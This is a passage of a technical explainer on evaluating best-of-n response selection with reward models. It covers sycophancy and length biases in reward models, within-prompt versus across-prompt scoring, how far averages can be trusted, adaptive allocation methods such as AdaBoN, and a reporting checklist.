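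| Reward model | Average on RewardBench 2 | Favours the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork–Llama, 8 billion parameters | 84.1% | 31% of questions |
| Skywork–Qwen, 8 billion | 78.4% | 24% |
| Allen AI Llama, 8 billion | 72.8% | 58% |

The model with the best benchmark score is not the least sycophantic of the three. The rates for the other two models were 43% and 63%. The comparison is approximate because each model could answer a different set of questions. One sentence from the user reversed the ranking on many questions but not on others, although the reward model could answer all of them.

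Fein and colleagues tried to remove the bias toward agreement by deleting a single direction from the reward model's internal state. They couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. Agreement deserves a high score on some prompts but not others, so penalising it equally on all of them is a poor fix.

The effect of length bias probably also varies between prompts. Fein and colleagues compared wrong answers to GSM8K problems with short and long versions of correct ones. An older reward model picked the correct answer more often when it was long, while several newer ones did so more often when it was short. The newer models would therefore tend to make more mistakes on prompts whose correct answers need long explanations. The reward models' accuracy also fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with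 an expression of uncertainty. An experimenter could measure a tilt for length or hedging in the same way as for sycophancy.

Correcting one bias can make another worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a penalty on long responses. The model's responses became shorter, but it also became overconfident and less accurate on TriviaQA, where it had to write its own answers. Accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions didn't change, so testing only on such questions would not have revealed the harm.

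This experiment involved training, but the same could happen when a corrected reward model is used to select responses. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing any correction under best-of-n or training and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy together. An experimenter who has split prompts by tilt should measure the tilt again after changing the reward model.

### Scores within a prompt and across prompts

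Some measures of reward-model quality barely test the ranking that best-of-n uses. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference ratings. Much of that correlation came from prompts on which all four responses were good or all four were bad. Within prompts, the correlation was only 0.27, and best-of-4 achieved 21% of the gain that perfect selection would have given over a random choice.

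Ties were part of the problem, since GPT-5 gave the same score to about two thirds of the pairs. In a separate best-of-2 test, prompting it to compare the two responses directly raised the share of the possible gain achieved from 21% to 61%. The test included some deliberately easy pairs, which inflated these figures. Even so, some near-zero effects in a best-of-n experiment may come from coarse scores and could change if the judge were prompted differently.

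In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) separate two uses of a reward model: choosing among responses to one prompt, and choosing the best responses from a pool that covers many prompts. Adding 5 to every score for one prompt can't change which of its responses best-of-n returns, but it could move all of that prompt's responses into the top 30% of the pool.

They tested this on 378 prompts with four human-rated responses each, keeping the top 30% of all the responses. For six reward models, they subtracted each prompt's typical score, estimated from separate responses. This left every ranking within a prompt unchanged, but the average helpfulness of the kept responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

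They also trained small reward models with and without information about each prompt's average rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model without this information ranked responses to the same prompt slightly more accurately (76.1% against 75.3%). But the responses it selected from the whole pool were rated 0.12 points lower than those the other model selected. A reward model that is better for filtering a dataset may therefore be worse for best-of-n.

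This is also a reason not to group prompts by their average reward-model score. Adding a different constant to each prompt's scores could completely rearrange such groups without changing any best-of-n result. The tilt is unaffected because it is a difference between scores for the same prompt, so the constant cancels.

Bias corrections can have the same weakness if they target a pattern in scores pooled across prompts. Fein and colleagues tested their correction for length bias on 512 general prompts with 64 responses each. It reduced the average strength of the within-prompt correlation between score and length from 0.10 to 0.04, and did better than an earlier correction fitted across prompts. On GSM8K, it raised average best-of-64 accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8%, so length bias probably caused few of the selection errors there.

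## Deciding whether the average is a fair summary

The same average effect can be a fair summary for one claim and misleading for another. The table shows this for three common claims, using the 100-prompt example in which selection raises the success rate by 0.5 on 20 prompts, lowers it by 0.2 on another 20 and leaves 60 unchanged.

| Claim | Numbers needed | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Selection gives more correct answers in total | Average effect on the prompts that users send | +0.06 |
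| Selection helps on a typical prompt | Median effect; shares of prompts helped and harmed | 0; 20% and 20% |
| Selection is safe to switch on | Share of prompts harmed; size of the losses | 20%; 0.2 each |

The average is the right figure for a claim about the total, however much the effect varies between prompts. If users send a million prompts with this mix, the operator can expect 60,000 more correct answers. But the average doesn't describe a typical prompt in this example, because selection changes nothing on most prompts.

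A safety claim needs the most evidence, because rare but severe harm barely moves an average. Suppose selection lowers the success rate by 0.9 on one prompt in 1,000. The average falls by 0.0009, too little for an ordinary benchmark to detect, but a service that answers a million prompts a day would return 900 more wrong answers. A random test set of 500 prompts would contain no such prompt 61% of the time. If an experimenter tests m random prompts and finds none harmed, the 95% upper limit on the share of harmed prompts is about 3/m. Finding no harm on 300 prompts therefore rules out only a share above 1%, provided each response pool is large enough to reveal harm.

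Equal changes in accuracy can also matter differently for safety. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) notes that a rise from 98% to 100% isn't the same underlying gain as a rise from 50% to 52%. The first removes every failure, while the second removes 4% of failures.

### The case for the average

The average is the most precise number a best-of-n experiment produces. In every best-of-16 design compared earlier, its standard error was less than a third of that for a single prompt's effect. The average also needs no assumption about how the effects are distributed, whereas estimating the share of harmed prompts requires a correction for noise and often such an assumption. These are good reasons to report the average first. But even if a larger experiment narrowed the average to 0.06 ± 0.001, selection could still harm no prompts or a fifth of them.

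Many operators can also choose only one n for all their traffic. The n with the highest average effect gives them the most correct answers, even if it harms some prompts. This is a strong argument for using the average, but it assumes that losing a correct answer does as much harm as gaining one does good. In the example, the gains total 10 per 100 prompts and the losses total 4. If a loss does more than 2.5 times as much harm as a gain does good, the operator should switch selection off. The operator can't calculate that threshold from the average gain of +0.06 alone. The argument also assumes that future prompts will have the same mix as the test set.

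Breaking results down by subgroup can lead to false findings, for the same reason that testing many single prompts can. The experimenter can reduce this risk by choosing the subgroups in advance, correcting for the number of tests, and confirming any finding on fresh responses.

*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) shows how to do this for single test items. It runs each item 50 times to examine what happens when a company replaces one commercial model with another. It then controls the false-discovery rate, ignores changes too small to matter in practice, and compares the results with those from shuffled data. It also cites an earlier study in which judging items from a single draw missed 42% of those that had reliably changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those that hadn't. Many false findings about items therefore come from drawing too few responses, which can be fixed by drawing more.

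Averages can be cherry-picked too. An author who tries ten reward models on four benchmarks has 40 averages to choose from, and the best of them will probably overstate the benefit.

### When the mix of prompts changes

An average effect can change sign when the mix of prompts changes, even if the effect on every prompt stays the same. Suppose selection has an effect of 0 on easy prompts, +0.15 on medium ones and −0.05 on hard ones. The table gives the average for two mixes.

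| | Easy | Middling | Hard | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of selection | 0 | +0.15 | −0.05 | |
| Test set | 30% | 50% | 20% | +0.065 |
| Users' prompts | 30% | 10% | 60% | −0.015 |

In the test set, middling prompts add 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 to the average and hard ones subtract 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.010. Among the users' prompts, middling ones add 0.015 and hard ones subtract 0.030. The average turns negative once there are more than three hard prompts for every middling one, whatever the share of easy prompts.

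If a paper reports the effect and the number of prompts for each group, readers can recalculate the average for their own mix of prompts. The new figure will usually be less precise. With 100 test prompts and a standard deviation of 0.23 within each group, the standard error rises from 0.023 for the original mix to 0.033 for the new one, because 20 hard prompts now account for 60% of the weight. The recalculated average of −0.015 would then be compatible with a modest benefit. The method also assumes that the users' hard prompts respond to selection as those in the test set do.

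Other evaluations of language models have the same weakness. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) found that model rankings depend on the benchmark's composition, and that two models with overall scores within 5 percentage points of each other can have very different strengths by category.

Changing the mix of responses can have a similar effect. In Landesberg's best-of-4 test, GPT-5 achieved 21.0% of the gain possible with perfect selection. Adding deliberately unhelpful responses raised that share to 67.2% because the test now contained many easy comparisons, although GPT-5 was no better at separating the similar responses.

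### From one experiment to a general claim

A larger set of prompts makes an average more precise for one combination of language model and reward model, but doesn't show how much the result would change with another. Landesberg compared five language models as judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts. They achieved between 18.6% and 69.4% of the possible gain, with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. In the main test of 5,000 prompts, GPT-5 achieved 21.0%, with a standard error of about 1 point. So testing a few more judges would show much more about how well language models select responses in general than testing another 5,000 prompts.

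The format of the reward model's input can change how average accuracy varies with n. Gui and colleagues generated 256 answers to each MATH-500 problem and scored them with a reward model called Tulu. When the input included both the problem and the answer, average accuracy peaked at n = 64, with no statistically significant fall afterwards. When it included only the answer, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was 6 points lower by n = 256. A third format kept a place for the problem but hid its text, and accuracy peaked at n = 96 with no significant fall. The answers and the reward model were the same each time, so a claim about Tulu on MATH-500 needs to specify the format.

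A result at one n cannot guarantee safety at a larger one. Gui and colleagues prove that if two reward models lead to the same results except among the top-scoring fraction δ of responses, their best-of-n success rates differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ. A fault confined to the top 0.01% of responses can therefore change a success rate by at most 0.6 percentage points at n = 64, but by up to 63 at n = 10,000. An author should state the largest n tested and make no claims about larger n.

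### Predicting effects before grading

Knowing that effects differ is useful to an operator who can treat prompts differently. Doing so requires predicting the effect for each prompt, because nobody grades the responses at the time of use.

The prediction has to be fairly good. In the 100-prompt example, suppose a predictor flags a share t of the harmed prompts and wrongly flags a share f of the helped ones, and the operator returns an ordinary response to every flagged prompt. The average effect becomes

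0.06 + 0.04t − 0.10f

A predictor that flags 60% of the harmed prompts and 25% of the helped ones gives 0.059, slightly worse than using no predictor. A predictor is worth using only if it flags harmed prompts at more than 2.5 times the rate of helped ones.

In a related test, Landesberg tried to predict which prompts would gain most from replacing the judge's choice with the best response. The gap between the judge's two highest scores was almost useless for this, since it was zero on 99% of prompts. Asking the judge for a confidence interval around each score worked better. Replacing the choice on the 25% of prompts with the widest intervals achieved 26% of the extra benefit that perfect targeting would have given over random targeting. So a judge's uncertainty helps somewhat in finding the prompts where its choices lose the most, but not nearly enough to identify most of them.

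### AdaBoN

Most adaptive methods try to predict where more responses will raise the score or find a correct answer. Raman, Asi and Kale (2026), in *AdaBoN*, divide a fixed number of responses among a batch of prompts in four steps:

1. Spend 75% of the budget equally, and score the responses with the reward model.
2. Estimate each prompt's distribution of scores by placing a small bell curve over every observed score and adding the curves together.
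3. Simulate how much each prompt's highest score would rise with one more response, two more, and so on.
4. Assign the remaining responses one at a time, always to the prompt with the largest expected rise.

The last step gives the best division if the estimated distributions are right, because each extra response to a prompt adds less to its expected highest score than the one before.

They illustrate the idea with two prompts whose success rates are 0.95 and 0.05. With perfect scoring and 25 responses to each, best-of-n solves 1.72 of the two prompts on average. Drawing ten responses to each and then using the remaining 30 on whichever prompt is still unsolved raises this to 1.87.

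The main experiments covered 12 pairs of language model and reward model, with 50 batches of five prompts from each of three datasets. The budget was 120 responses per prompt, and step 1 used 90 of them. The result for each batch was the estimated probability that the sum of the five prompts' highest scores exceeded the sum under an equal division of the budget, counting ties as half.

| Dataset | Median batch win rate, lowest to highest of the 12 pairs |
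|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 0.54 to 0.62 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.53 to 0.60 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.49 to 0.61 |

An equal division would score 0.50 against itself, so the improvement is consistent but modest. The weakest result came from pairing a Qwen model with the reward model ArmoRM. Its score distributions were mostly left-skewed, and for those an equal division is already close to optimal. The advantage generally grew with the number of prompts in a batch. A simpler rule that assigned the remaining responses in proportion to the spread of each prompt's scores did no better than an equal division.

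Raman and colleagues also report that AdaBoN competes with an equal split of a budget 20% larger. Their measure takes the probability that AdaBoN does at least as well as an equal split, and sums it over equal-split budgets from 1 to 240 responses per prompt. The medians on AlpacaEval were 148 to 153. But plain best-of-120 on a single prompt would score about 132, because it matches or beats best-of-N with probability 120/(120 + N), so the medians should be compared with that score rather than with 120.

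For individual prompts, AdaBoN's median probability of doing at least as well as an equal division of responses was only 0.51 to 0.52. This gives some reassurance against large losses in score, but all these results measure the reward model's score, not true quality. AdaBoN gives more responses to prompts whose highest scores are still rising, which may include prompts where the reward model scores wrong answers above correct ones.

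In the two-group example from the section on average curves, the success rate is 1 − 0.7ⁿ on a prompt from the first group and 0.9ⁿ on one from the second. With eight responses each, average accuracy over one prompt of each kind is 0.69. If the second prompt's highest reward-model score is rising faster, an allocator might give that prompt 12 responses and the first prompt four. The total reward-model score would rise, but average accuracy would fall to 0.52. AdaBoN can't detect this without some measure of true quality. Best-of-Tails and early stopping based on the tail of the scores have the same limitation.

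AdaBoN also needs several prompts at once. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, point out that with a single prompt it always uses the full budget but splits it into two rounds, so it takes twice as long as best-of-n for no benefit. Their alternative draws a first batch of responses to one prompt, then draws a second only if the likely improvement justifies the wait, which it predicts from the time the first batch took. In simulations, it reached the same reward as best-of-n with a lower combined total of responses and time.

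The method measures improvement by reward quantile, the share of a prompt's responses that score no higher. On this scale, the expected result of best-of-n is n/(n + 1) for every prompt. This makes prompts with different score ranges comparable, but it also removes differences in how much their scores could improve. Before the first batch, the method therefore gives no basis for expecting selection to help more on one prompt than on another.

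### Sample budgets from predicted difficulty

Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training*, predict a new prompt's difficulty without sampling any responses to it. During reinforcement learning, they trained a small second model to predict the language model's success rate on a prompt from the prompt's text and recent training results. They then used its predictions to divide responses among test prompts. Every prompt got a tenth of the usual number, and the rest went to prompts in a chosen range of predicted difficulty, such as the hardest 60% of MATH-500.

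The reasoning comes from the formula for coverage, in which one more response after the first k raises coverage by p(1 − p)ᵏ. A ninth response therefore adds 3.3 points when p = 0.05, but only 0.2 points when p = 0.5. In the best cases, the method used 36.4% fewer responses with no loss of coverage, or raised coverage by a relative 3.2% with the same number of responses. Its predictions were less accurate for tasks unlike the training problems. The researchers tuned the range of difficulty by checking coverage at small budgets, so the method needs some graded responses from the new task.

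Coverage can't fall as n grows, so these results can't reveal harm from selection. With an imperfect reward model, the hard prompts that get the most extra responses may also gain little, as the section on difficulty showed.

*Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation with Evolving In-Context Demonstrations* (2026) describes a method that drops each question once the model has answered it correctly and adds solved questions to the prompts for similar unsolved ones. In a test on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, adding solved questions to prompts raised coverage with eight responses from 85.9% to 87.9%, or about four questions. However, the full method uses the correct answers to decide which questions to drop, so an operator could use it this way only where answers can be checked automatically, such as by running tests on a computer program.

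*Interpretable Adaptive Sampling for LLM Test-Time Scaling* (Kashaniyan and Jannesari, 2026) describes a controller that sets the number of responses by written rules that a person can inspect. For example, a complex prompt on which the model has low confidence gets a very high number of responses. The rules use fuzzy logic, which lets a prompt count as partly medium and partly hard, so the number changes gradually. The selector combines the language model's own token probabilities with a form of voting, instead of using a reward model.

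They compared the controller with a fixed eight responses per prompt, using the same selector for both. Across two small language models and two mathematics benchmarks, the controller used 1.4% to 14.5% fewer responses. The largest reduction was with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH, where accuracy fell from 31.5% to 29.7%. On GSM8K, the same model used 3.9% fewer responses and its accuracy rose from 45.9% to 46.4%. The next table gives the MATH results for the other model, Phi-3-mini.

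| Budget rule | Average responses per prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1 | 45.7% |
| Fixed | 5 | 54.3% |
| Adaptive | 7.07 | 57.0% |
| Fixed | 8 | 57.4% |
| Adaptive, with the confidence signal neutralised | 8 | 60.1% |

A straight line between the fixed results for five and eight responses gives 56.4% at 7.07 responses, so a fixed budget of seven would probably have done about as well as the controller. The comparison is also noisy. Every prompt in the last row got eight responses, since the average and maximum are both eight, so the procedure appears to be the same as in the row above, but accuracy differs by 2.7 points. The experiment supports the claim that the controller's decisions are easy to inspect, but gives little evidence that it identifies which prompts need more responses.

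Their tests also show that a good budget can't make up for a bad selector. On SciQ, a set of short science questions, the Qwen model's accuracy fell from 36.5% with one response to 19.1% with plain best-of-3. Choosing among three responses can lower a prompt's success rate p by at most p − p³, which never exceeds 38.5 points. Since the average fell by 17.4 points, at least 45% of the questions must have got worse, or roughly 35% after allowing for sampling noise. The voting selector reached 37.6% accuracy with about seven responses.

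### A checklist for authors and reviewers

An author can use the following list when writing up a best-of-n experiment, and a reviewer can use it to find what is missing.

1. **Claim.** State whether the result concerns total benefit, a typical prompt or the absence of harm.
2. **Set-up.** Name the language model, the reward model and its input format, the temperature, every n tested and the rule for ties.
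3. **Prompts.** Give their source and number, the mix of types, and any exclusions.
4. **Responses.** Give the pool size for each prompt and the estimator.
5. **True quality.** Explain who or what graded the responses, and whether the grader might share the reward model's errors.
6. **Average.** Report the baseline, the average effect and a standard error that reflects the choice of prompts.
7. **Distribution.** Report the shares of prompts that gain and lose more than a stated amount, and the summed harm, all corrected for noise.
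8. **Groups.** Say which groups were chosen in advance, and give the effect and number of prompts for each.
9. **Scope.** Limit the claim to the models, reward models and values of n tested.
10. **Data.** Publish the score and grade of every response, so that others can calculate whatever the paper leaves out.

Landesberg's best-of-4 result, that GPT-5 achieved 21.0% of the possible gain, does well on several of these points. The claim is about an average, and the 95% interval of 18.9% to 23.3% comes from resampling whole prompts. The paper names the exact version of the judge, breaks ties at random and tests five other judges on a smaller sample.

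The responses are a weaker point. Each prompt has four fixed candidates: two from one Llama model, a third from the same model with different instructions, and a fourth from a larger Llama model, so the experiment tests choosing between systems as well as between draws from one model. A pilot with four fresh draws from a single model and different judges achieved only 2.2% of the possible gain, but it had just 24 prompts. The grades are reference scores that came with the dataset, which the paper acknowledges are only a proxy for true quality.

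The main results give the gain only as a percentage of what was possible, but data in an appendix allow an estimate of its absolute size. Replacing GPT-5's choice with the best response on a random 10%, 25% or 50% of prompts gives average quality of 0.785, 0.795 or 0.812, respectively. Extending the line through these points gives about 0.778 with no replacements and 0.846 with all of them. If GPT-5 achieved 21% of the possible gain, a random choice would score about 0.760, so selection raised average quality by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

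The largest omission in the main results is how the gains vary across prompts. GPT-5 picked the best response on 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% for a random choice, but harm should be measured by the number of prompts on which its choice was worse than the average of the four candidates. The paper recommends four measures as a minimum for such reports. All four are averages or correlations over many prompts, so a report could include them all and still leave out harm. Anyone with the existing scores and grades could calculate the count without generating another response.
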